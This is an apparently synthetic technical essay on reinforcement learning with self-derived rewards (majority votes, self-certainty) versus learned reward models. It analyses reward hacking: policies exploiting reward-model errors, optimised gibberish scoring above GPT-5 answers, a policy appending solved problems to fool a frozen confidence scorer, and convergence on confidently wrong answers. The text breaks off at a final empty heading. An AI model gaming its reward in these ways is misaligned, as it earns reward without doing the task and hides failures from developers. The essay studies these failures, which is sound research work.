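# Rewards computed from a model's own outputs: why they are hard to fool and why they drift

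## Rewards computed from a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores usually come from a list of correct answers or from a second network that imitates human judgement, but since 2025 many research groups have computed them from the model's own responses. Suppose a model answers one mathematics question eight times, and five of the responses end in 42, two in 36 and one in 40. The training program has no answer key, so it treats the most frequent answer, 42, as correct. It gives a reward of 1 to each of the five responses that end in 42 and 0 to the other three, then adjusts the model to make responses like those five more likely. When the same question comes up again, the updated model produces eight new responses and the program counts their answers again.

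### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ in their reasoning, and sometimes also in their final answer. The probability of an *answer* is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in it. The vote share, here 5/8, is an estimate of that sum.

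A policy-gradient method changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make response $y_i$ more probable. The number $A_i$, the *advantage*, sets how far to move in that direction, or, if it is negative, how far to move the opposite way.

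Most of the work on self-derived rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each response against the others that the model gave to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the example, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each response ending in 42 gets an advantage of +0.77, each of the other three gets −1.29, and the eight advantages add up to zero. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so a sound line of reasoning that ends in 36 loses probability along with its answer. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, gives advantages of +0.72 and −1.21.

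If all 8 responses agree, every numerator is zero. Implementations such as the one in *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages are zero. A unanimous group therefore earns the highest possible reward but provides no further training signal, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary. In a vote of 7 to 1, the seven samples that agree get +0.38 each and the dissenting one gets −2.65. The total upward push on the majority answer is 68% of what it is at 5 to 3; without the division it would be 47%. So the method keeps pushing fairly hard towards agreement even when little disagreement remains.

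Practical versions of GRPO also limit the size of each step. They clip the ratio between a response's new and old probability. Many also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy's probability distribution is from that of a reference copy.

### Three sources of reward

The update does not depend on where the rewards come from. For a gold reward, the program compares the model's final answer with a trusted reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Someone must first have solved the problem or, for code, written tests.

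A learned reward model is a separate network trained to score responses, often on human comparisons between pairs of them. It can score a poem or a piece of advice, for which no answer key exists. Developers normally keep it fixed while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath*, which used a learned reward model, warned that an old one may stop being good enough as the policy changes, so it retrained the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

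The policy itself is the remaining source. How much that changes depends on the question, as the advantages in the 8-response example show:

| Final answer | Responses | Vote reward | Gold reward, if 42 is correct | Gold reward, if 36 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 36 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 40 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If 42 is correct, the vote and the answer key produce the same update. If 36 is correct, the vote lowers the probability of the two correct responses, which the answer key would have raised. If the correct answer is 17 and no response found it, the answer key gives all eight responses a reward of 0. Every advantage is then 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas the vote still moves it towards 42.

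### Votes and confidence scores

The majority-vote reward has a short definition. Let $a_i$ be the final answer in response $i$. Then

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf 1\{a_j = a\}, \qquad r_i = \mathbf 1\{a_i = \hat a\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The winning answer $\hat a$ is the *pseudo-label*: it does the job of a correct answer without anyone having checked it. "Majority" is a loose word here. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, observe, the rule is really one of plurality, since the most frequent answer wins even if most responses disagree with it. Ties need a rule as well; Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, take the shortest of the tied answers.

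With a finite group of samples, the vote can also miss the answer that the policy favours. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the error of a policy whose favourite answer is wrong. If there are only two possible answers and the policy gives one a probability of 0.6, that answer wins a majority of nine samples about 73% of the time, and of 65 samples about 95% of the time. More samples make the vote a better estimate of what the policy prefers, but do not make that preference more likely to be correct.

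Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues use, ignores agreement between responses and looks inside each one. At every token the model has a probability distribution over its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence of these distributions from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

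Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part already written. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the divergence is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.43 if their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. It grows without limit as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero. Zhao and colleagues change the GRPO formula only by replacing $r$ with $u$. In the 8-response example, the five responses ending in 42 would then have five different rewards, and the single response ending in 40 could have the highest reward of all if the model wrote it with the most confidence.

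Two related rewards recur in the literature. An entropy reward is the negative of the average entropy (spread) of the next-token distributions. It also favours peaked predictions, but it has a maximum because entropy cannot fall below zero. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a semantic-cluster reward, which groups responses by meaning and gives each response a reward equal to its cluster's share of all the responses (0.625, 0.25 or 0.125 in the example). *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into certainty-based rewards, such as self-certainty and entropy, and ensemble-based rewards, such as votes and clusters.

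### What "non-parametric" means

Researchers sometimes describe self-derived rewards as non-parametric, a term that fits some of them much better than others. A parameter here is a number fitted to data during training, and counting votes uses none. The program takes eight final answers, counts them and returns a zero or one for each, without access to the model's weights. It does need a way to extract the final answer and decide when two answers are the same. A few hand-written rules are enough for mathematics, but He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no such criterion, which limits where voting works.

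Self-certainty also adds no new network, but the policy's own network computes it, so the scorer has as many fitted parameters as the model. A developer can therefore freeze a copy of the policy and use it to score the policy's responses. That copy is a frozen neural scorer, built much like a learned reward model. The same can't be done with a count, which has no weights. Whether semantic clustering uses fitted parameters depends on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues group mathematical answers with regular expressions, which are text-matching rules, but allow a small language model to judge whether two free-form answers mean the same thing. That small model has fitted parameters and makes errors of its own.

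Neither voting nor self-certainty uses a separately trained scorer, but only voting computes the reward without fitted parameters. An argument that relies on there being no network to fool therefore applies to votes counted by rule, but not automatically to confidence.

### Why train without labels

The most obvious reason to compute rewards from a model's own answers is the cost of labels. Fang and colleagues give clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where labelling takes expert knowledge and a lot of expert time. A longer-term reason, given by He and colleagues, is that as models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field, people become less able to supply reliable answers, however much they are paid.

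*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) traces learning from a model's own majority answers to earlier methods that fine-tuned models on self-consistent answers, the ones that repeated sampling produced most often. The current wave began in spring 2025, when several groups used such signals in online reinforcement learning and recomputed them as the model changed. The best-known example is test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They drew 64 responses to each question for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. The accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the benchmark MATH-500. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions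 themselves, though without their answers, so these figures measure adaptation to a known set of problems.

Zhao and colleagues compared all three kinds of signal in the same training loop, keeping training and test questions separate. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems with 7 responses each, then tested it on MATH-500. Its score rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with reference answers, 63.6% with the vote and 61.2% with self-certainty. For a small model on school-competition mathematics, training on reference answers gave no measurable gain over training on the vote. Much of the later work disputes how far this result extends to harder questions, larger models or longer training.

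### Two claims about self-derived rewards

One claim is that a reward derived from the model's own outputs gives the policy no adversarial inputs, which are bad responses that a fixed scorer rates highly. Policies trained against learned reward models do find such responses. A majority vote seems to rule them out, because a response earns reward only if its final answer is the most common one, however the response is worded. Zuo and colleagues say that a majority vote, being derived from the model itself, "mitigates reward hacking", which means earning reward without doing the task.

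In the same month, Zhang and colleagues warned of nearly the opposite. They held that checking against correct answers inherently resists reward hacking, whereas unsupervised entropy objectives "may permit trivial solutions", such as growing confident in a frequent wrong answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "reward hacking" can mean either that a single response manipulates the vote count or that the whole policy shifts and changes the count. A single response cannot do this, but the whole policy can because it produces all the votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents an extreme case, in which a model comes to answer 0 to unrelated science questions and receives the full reward each time.

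This also means that the reward changes with the policy. A gold reward is a fixed function $r(x,y)$, so the same response to the same prompt earns the same amount throughout training. A vote reward also depends on the model's weights, because they determine which answers the other responses contain. A response ending in 36 that earns 0 today could have earned 1 from an earlier or later version of the same model. The update rule treats each batch of rewards as given and doesn't account for the slight change in the reward function from one batch to the next.

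Zuo and colleagues consider this a strength, reasoning that a better model's votes produce better labels for its next step. Other papers describe the same loop reinforcing errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer earning reward and gaining a larger share of the vote each round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that the vote reward drives the policy's most probable answer towards probability 1 even when it is wrong, and *Co-RL* (2026) derives what it calls "self-confirming dynamics" from the GRPO advantages. In both accounts, the vote amplifies the answers the model already tends to give, and the disagreement is mostly about how often those answers are right.

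The claims that these rewards are hard to fool and that they drift are hard to accept or reject separately, because both rest on the scorer changing with the policy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, a key reason fixed scorers fail is that the policy moves away from the responses on which they were reliable. A scorer that changes with the policy avoids this mismatch, but it also removes the fixed standard that could reveal when both have gone wrong together. The survey warns that the two may settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking.

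## Why a separate reward model can be fooled and a vote cannot be in the same way

To train a learned reward model, developers have to turn human comparisons into scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

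$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to an 88% chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts a network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network then returns a score for any string of tokens, but the training data constrain its scores only on responses similar to those compared. Its scores on other strings are extrapolations.

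A policy can learn to exploit errors in that extrapolation without planning to. Suppose it writes 16 responses to a prompt, and one happens to have an odd feature that the reward model overrates. If the other 15 have equal scores, the GRPO formula gives the odd response an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or +3.87, and each of the others −0.26, however large or small the gap in scores is. The update makes the odd response more probable, so later groups contain more responses like it, and variants that score still higher become more probable in turn. Even a kind of response with a probability of 0.01 appears at least once in about 15% of groups of 16. As training continues, the policy produces fewer responses of the kind that people compared, but the reward model is fixed, so it keeps making the same error.

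A KL penalty limits this process but doesn't remove its cause. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose all ordinary responses score 2, while one overrated response, with an initial probability of one in a million, scores 20. At $\beta = 1$, the overrated response ends up with 98.5% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gets only 0.8%, but the stronger penalty also halves the exponent for responses that really are better, so the policy favors them less.

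### Overoptimisation

Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both that model and the original. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the original's rose and then fell.

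Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. In their experiments $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew, so the policy could move further before its true score began to fall. The size of the policy mattered less than they expected. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

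Random error alone would not produce this fall. If the imitation's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would favor some responses only because of their noise, but the expected true score would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses outside the reward model's training data. In their example, the longer answer is always the better one in the comparisons, so a reward model can learn that longer is better, and the policy will lengthen its answers past the point where that is true.

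Leaving out the separate reward model does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. *Direct alignment* methods fit the policy directly to a set of preference comparisons, without training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula above also describes these methods accurately, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score. The comparisons are a limited, fixed record of what people prefer, and a policy can move beyond what they cover. So any protection a vote gives against overoptimisation must come from something more specific than the lack of a reward model.

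Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, treating its scores as the true ones, and trained imitations of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and picked the one the imitation scored highest from subsets of varying size. The best true score they reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest imitation, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%.

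Their theory accounts for the slow growth. In a simplified world where the qualities of different responses are independent, $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, and the data give no reason to expect any other response to be better or worse than average. A policy can therefore gain at most the expected lead of the best of those $2M$ responses over the average one. If all of them suit the prompt, the upper limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the independence assumption underestimates how much they can learn from the comparisons. The experiments also selected and reweighted responses from an unchanged policy, whereas a policy in training can reach responses that its initial version would almost never produce.

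### Gibberish with high scores

In the cases above, the overrated responses were still readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a reward model would also give high scores to obviously meaningless text. They used GRPO to train a language model to raise the scores of a fixed reward model, using no information about the reward model except those scores. They removed the KL penalty and did not require the scored text to be natural language. They targeted two reward models, one built on Llama that had come first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, and a sister model built on Qwen. For the evaluation, they took eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared each response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

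| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Above the GPT-5 answer | Qwen-based model: mean score | Above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, one form of search | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, another form of search | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The random tokens are just as unfamiliar to the reward model as the optimised gibberish, yet they get very low scores. Unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to earn a high score, and something has to find the particular strings that the model overrates. Reinforcement learning found such strings from a poor start. In the most successful search, only 1.1% of the responses beat the GPT-5 answer before training. The errors can also be narrow. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues shortened one set of gibberish responses from 2,048 tokens to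 1,792, the mean score fell from above +30 to about +7.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues had set out to find such text. An ordinary training run is more likely to produce padding or flattery than nonsense, because it starts from readable text, usually has a KL penalty and often ends before the text becomes unreadable. But the experiment shows that a top-ranked reward model contains very large errors and that a common training algorithm can find them from the scores alone.

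### The argument for the vote

Zuo and colleagues claim in a single clause that the vote mitigates reward hacking. The only reason they give is that the vote comes from the model itself, which is equally true of self-certainty. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), makes a related argument. It describes dedicated reward models as prone to overfitting and reward hacking, and methods without one as simpler and usually more stable, though tied to particular tasks. But its examples of methods without a reward model include direct preference optimisation, and direct alignment methods of this kind overoptimise in the same way as reward models. So neither the vote's origin in the model nor the absence of a reward model is enough to support the claim.

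The vote's score depends only on the extracted answers and their counts, so a string of tokens that would raise a reward model's score has no effect unless it changes the extracted answer.

The argument also assumes that a response earns nothing if no other response agrees with it, so a rare discovery cannot be reinforced as it could be under a reward model. It further assumes that the reward has no fixed error that the policy could find once and exploit for the rest of training. All of these premises are partly true, and they fail in different cases.

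### What a lone odd answer earns

Take an odd answer that the policy gives with probability 0.01, and a group of 16 samples. The odd answer appears at least twice with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{16} - 16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{15} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1%. Even then it gets no reward unless it also outnumbers the leading answer. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.6, the odd one beats it in fewer than one group in 500,000. In nearly every group where the odd answer appears, its reward is 0 and its advantage is negative, so the update makes it rarer. A learned reward model that overrated the same response would have reinforced it on its first appearance.

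This protection depends on the other votes being concentrated, and on hard questions they often are not. Zuo and colleagues report that on the AIME 2024 competition problems, the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its answers. With 16 samples, an answer with probability 0.01 would outnumber such a leading answer in about 1.2% of groups. It would also have to beat every other answer to win the vote, but outnumbering the leading answer is thousands of times more likely than before. With 64 samples, the number Zuo and colleagues used, that chance drops to about one in 10,000.

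If the answers are more scattered still, the counts have little effect on which one is rewarded. With 100 possible answers, each with probability 0.01, about 28% of groups of 16 contain no repeated answer, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines which one gets the reward. *SeRL* chooses the shortest of the tied answers, which would reward brevity rather than agreement. A policy could then learn to give short answers to questions it can't solve.

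A small set of possible answers weakens the argument in another way. In a multiple-choice test with four options, no option is rare. A policy that guesses at random gives each a probability of 0.25, and whichever option comes out ahead by chance receives the reward. The vote's ability to exclude rare answers therefore offers little protection.

### The extractor and the clustering model

The vote counts extracted answers, so faults in the extractor also affect the vote. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) define the extractor as a deterministic function from a response to an answer. They warn that models trained on agreement can converge on a popular wrong answer, often by exploiting superficial features such as formatting conventions. The warning does not include a count of how often the extractor is to blame.

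An extractor could contribute when responses have no readable final answer, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens. If it returns the same empty value for all of them, and the program counts that value like any other, five unfinished responses count as agreeing and can win the vote. The short program that Zuo and colleagues print for the vote reward has no separate step for this case, although a working implementation may handle it inside the extractor. Matching rules can cause similar trouble. A rule that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers splits votes that should be counted together, and one that ignores units combines votes for different answers.

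The extractor and the matching rule are fixed functions, so a policy can learn to exploit them as it might exploit a reward model, but it has much less to gain. The Llama-based reward model scored gibberish more than twice as high as a good answer, whereas a response that confuses the extractor still counts as one vote and can earn at most 1, and only if its recorded answer matches the winner. A formatting trick in one response therefore helps little, unless it makes the extractor record the popular answer when the response reached another. The trick itself can decide the vote only if many responses use it.

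The extractor also ignores everything before the final answer, so a response that guesses the most common answer gets the same reward as one that derives it. A program that compares final answers with an answer key has the same weakness.

Semantic clustering, which extends the vote to free-form answers, is a more serious exception. A language model used to judge whether answers match is, like a reward model, a fixed network fitted to limited data. An adversarial input for it would be text that it classifies as equivalent to almost any answer. A response containing that text would join the largest cluster and receive its reward on the first attempt, without actually matching the other answers.

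None of the works discussed here measured this, but networks with similar jobs have failed in similar ways. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite earlier findings that short stock phrases can raise the scores given by language models acting as judges, and that empty characters or malformed tokens can disrupt models that check answers in reinforcement learning. With confidence rewards, a policy learned to exploit a frozen copy of itself that scored its self-certainty. The reward is still limited, since no cluster can hold more than all the responses. But an odd response can now be rewarded without others like it, so the main protection that counting offered is gone.

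### Errors that move with the policy

A learned reward model has an error on every response, which is the difference between the score it gives and the score the response deserves. These errors stay fixed during training, so the policy can learn to exploit them. A vote counted by rule has no fixed errors to exploit, because the reward for an answer changes as the policy changes.

Gao and colleagues give a way to estimate what a moving scorer is worth. They consider developers who replace the reward model $k$ times during training, each time using new human comparisons of the policy's recent responses. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances from one replacement to the next add up, the final true score rises by

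$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Replacing the reward model updates the training data to match the policy's current responses. The gain comes from the part of the formula that Gao and colleagues associate with responses outside the training data. Replacement does not change the loss from ordinary noise.

A vote seems to take this idea to its limit in how often the scorer is replaced, since the program recounts the answers for every group. However, each new count adds only more samples from the policy, whereas a new reward model adds new human judgements to the training loop. Recounting can keep the policy's outputs close to those the scorer is based on, but it provides no evidence about which answers are correct. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect frequent recounting to improve accuracy.

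A vote's errors can also last, even though no frozen function stores them, because each update tends to add votes to a wrong answer that already leads. The policy has to search for errors in a reward model, as the low scores of random gibberish showed, but a vote's error is already the policy's most common answer.

### Hackability and fixed rewards

A formal definition of reward hacking helps to separate these cases. In Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the basic quantity is the value $J(\pi)$ of a policy, the total reward it can expect. Take two reward functions, $R_1$ for the proxy and $R_2$ for what people really want. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if that set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

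$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy but makes the real outcome worse. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, not that a training algorithm would move from one to the other.

Skalse and colleagues use a household robot to illustrate how a proxy reward can favor a worse policy. The robot's owner values cleaning each of three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 but has a true value of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse policy higher, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

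The second reward also becomes hackable when policies can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 30% of the time, while another cleans only the attic, half the time. The first has a proxy value of 0.3 and a true value of 1.3, and the second has 0.5 for both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy value. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The stochastic case is the relevant one for language models because they sample their responses at random.

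The proof relies on a fixed reward. For a single prompt, the value of a language model is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Each response contributes its probability times a constant. If two such sums rank policies differently, it is always possible to move some probability in a direction that raises one sum and lowers the other. Fixing the pseudo-label does not avoid this. If a program declares 42 correct once and for all when the right answer is 36, moving probability from 36 to 42 raises the proxy and lowers accuracy.

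In a live vote, the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on $\pi$ instead of staying constant. The inequality $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ then compares two policies scored by different reward functions, and the value is no longer linear in the probabilities. For example, the chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. The definition does not cover such rewards, so the theorem does not apply as stated.

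One can still apply the two inequalities to the average reward each policy earns from its own votes. Suppose $\pi$ gives the correct answer, 36, with probability 0.6 and 42 with probability 0.4, while $\pi'$ always gives 42. In a large group, $\pi$ earns an average vote reward of about 0.6 with 60% accuracy, while $\pi'$ earns 1 with 0% accuracy. The vote is therefore hackable as a measure of whole policies, even without any strange text.

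### One response or the whole distribution

Both results make sense given what each scorer takes as input. A learned reward model scores one response at a time, so an adversarial input to it is a single response. A vote scores a whole group, so an adversarial input to it is a group of responses. The rule that maps 16 responses to 16 rewards is also fixed, and it can give the maximum reward to bad work. For example, it does so when all 16 responses have the same wrong answer, an input that can be found without an optimisation algorithm.

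The policy cannot choose which responses make up a group. It draws each one separately from the same distribution, so it can get unanimous groups regularly only by changing that distribution. If an answer has probability 0.6, all 16 responses in a group will give it about 0.03% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 19%, and at 0.99 to 85%. With a reward model, the policy can benefit from finding a single response that occurs once in a million samples. To do well under a vote, it has to move most of its probability onto one answer, and the easiest choice is the answer that already leads.

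A developer who reads the responses that a failing reward model scores highest has a good chance of noticing the padding or nonsense. When a policy trained on a vote has settled on a wrong answer, the problem is harder to see, because each response may contain ordinary-looking mathematics and a plausible number, and the reward is at its maximum. The developer would find the error only by comparing the responses with something outside the group, such as a reference answer or the answers the policy gave before training.

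## Scoring with a frozen copy of the model or with the current one

If self-derived rewards are hard to fool because the scorer changes with the policy, then freezing the scorer should make it easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested this with self-certainty, the confidence reward. They compared computing it from the probabilities of the policy in training with computing it from those of a copy saved before training began, keeping everything else the same.

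### The appended problem

One policy trained on scores from the fixed base model, and another trained on scores from its own current version. Each update used 224 responses, a quarter of the 896 in the main runs. If each problem had seven responses, as in those runs, each update covered 32 problems. Around the 100th update, after roughly 3,200 problems, the policy scored by the fixed model learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy on validation problems collapsed. The policy scored by its current version did not learn this trick, and its training stayed stable.

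The trick works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens with an average score of 16, and the policy appends 400 tokens that are easier for the scorer to predict, with an average of 22. The response now scores 19, although the answer to the question hasn't changed. A solved exercise in a familiar format is plausibly this easy to predict. The frozen scorer began as an exact copy of the policy, yet within 100 updates it had the same weakness as a learned reward model. Taking the scorer from the model itself therefore doesn't prevent this exploit if the scorer stays fixed.

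Zhao and colleagues' only explanation for the live scorer's success is that the reward evolves with the policy. Part of the reason may be that GRPO compares responses within a group. As the policy grows more certain of its ordinary answers, a live scorer gives them higher scores, which reduces the appended text's lead over them. With a frozen scorer, that lead stays the same for the same answers.

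That can't be the whole explanation, because very similar behavior appeared with a live scorer on a larger model. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B would solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training on live self-certainty made this more pronounced. Zhao and colleagues got stable runs after simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. Their prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model also included an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer. Some of the protection may therefore come from the prompt and the training settings.

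After training with the current model as the scorer, correct responses on MATH-500 still had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and the separation was clearer than in a model trained on reference answers. This is good evidence that the policy had not yet learned to be confident regardless of correctness by the end of that run, but the main runs were short.

### Two ways to raise expected confidence

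With a live scorer, the weights $\theta$ affect the expected reward twice, through the probability of each response and through its score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, u_\theta(x,y).$$

Applying the product rule, and writing $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ as $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[u_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{response term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta u_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{score term}}.$$

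The response term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score term changes the weights so that the same responses receive higher scores. With a frozen scorer, $u$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the score term is zero and the response term is the whole gradient.

INTUITOR, Zhao and colleagues' method, keeps only the response term. Like any GRPO method, it treats the scores as constants, so when the current model does the scoring, the update doesn't follow the full gradient of expected self-certainty.

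The score at each position depends on the model's whole distribution there, not on the token drawn, so all one-token responses to a prompt have the same self-certainty. Their advantages are therefore zero, and INTUITOR learns nothing from them, but the score term would still make the distribution more peaked. In longer responses, the response term mainly favors words that lead to text the model can predict confidently. If some responses begin with "Step" and others with "Perhaps", and the model is more certain of what follows "Step", the response term makes "Step" more common, while the score term sharpens the predictions after both words.

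The score term has a simple form. A language model computes each distribution from one raw number per token, called a logit. For a single position, the derivative of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{|V|},$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability. Following this gradient raises the logit of every token that is more probable than under a uniform distribution and lowers all the others, whether or not the response is correct. In a four-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the derivatives are +0.45 and three times −0.15. At 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 they are +0.72 and three times −0.24. The push gets stronger as the model becomes more certain, and self-certainty has no maximum at which it would stop.

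Zhao and colleagues tested direct optimisation by using negative self-certainty as the loss. Differentiating this loss on sampled responses in the usual way gives only the score term of the gradient, because sampling a token is not differentiable. Self-certainty rose quickly. Accuracy also rose at first, which suggests that confidence carries some useful information, but then the model collapsed. INTUITOR trained stably in the same comparison and performed better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its use of self-certainty only as a relative weight. Under GRPO, raising the scores of all the responses in a group by the same amount does not change their weights.

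Leaving out the score term removes a fast route to collapse, but the scores can still drift because the same weights produce both the responses and the scores. When an update makes a confident response more likely, it usually also makes the model's predictions along that response more peaked, so similar responses score higher in the next batch.

This process doesn't have to slow down, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. Scores of 20.00, 20.01 and 20.02 produce almost the same advantages as scores of 14, 17 and 20. Confidence scores nearly always differ slightly, so INTUITOR, unlike a reward based on voting, can keep changing the model long after its answers have become identical.

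### Live self-certainty over longer runs

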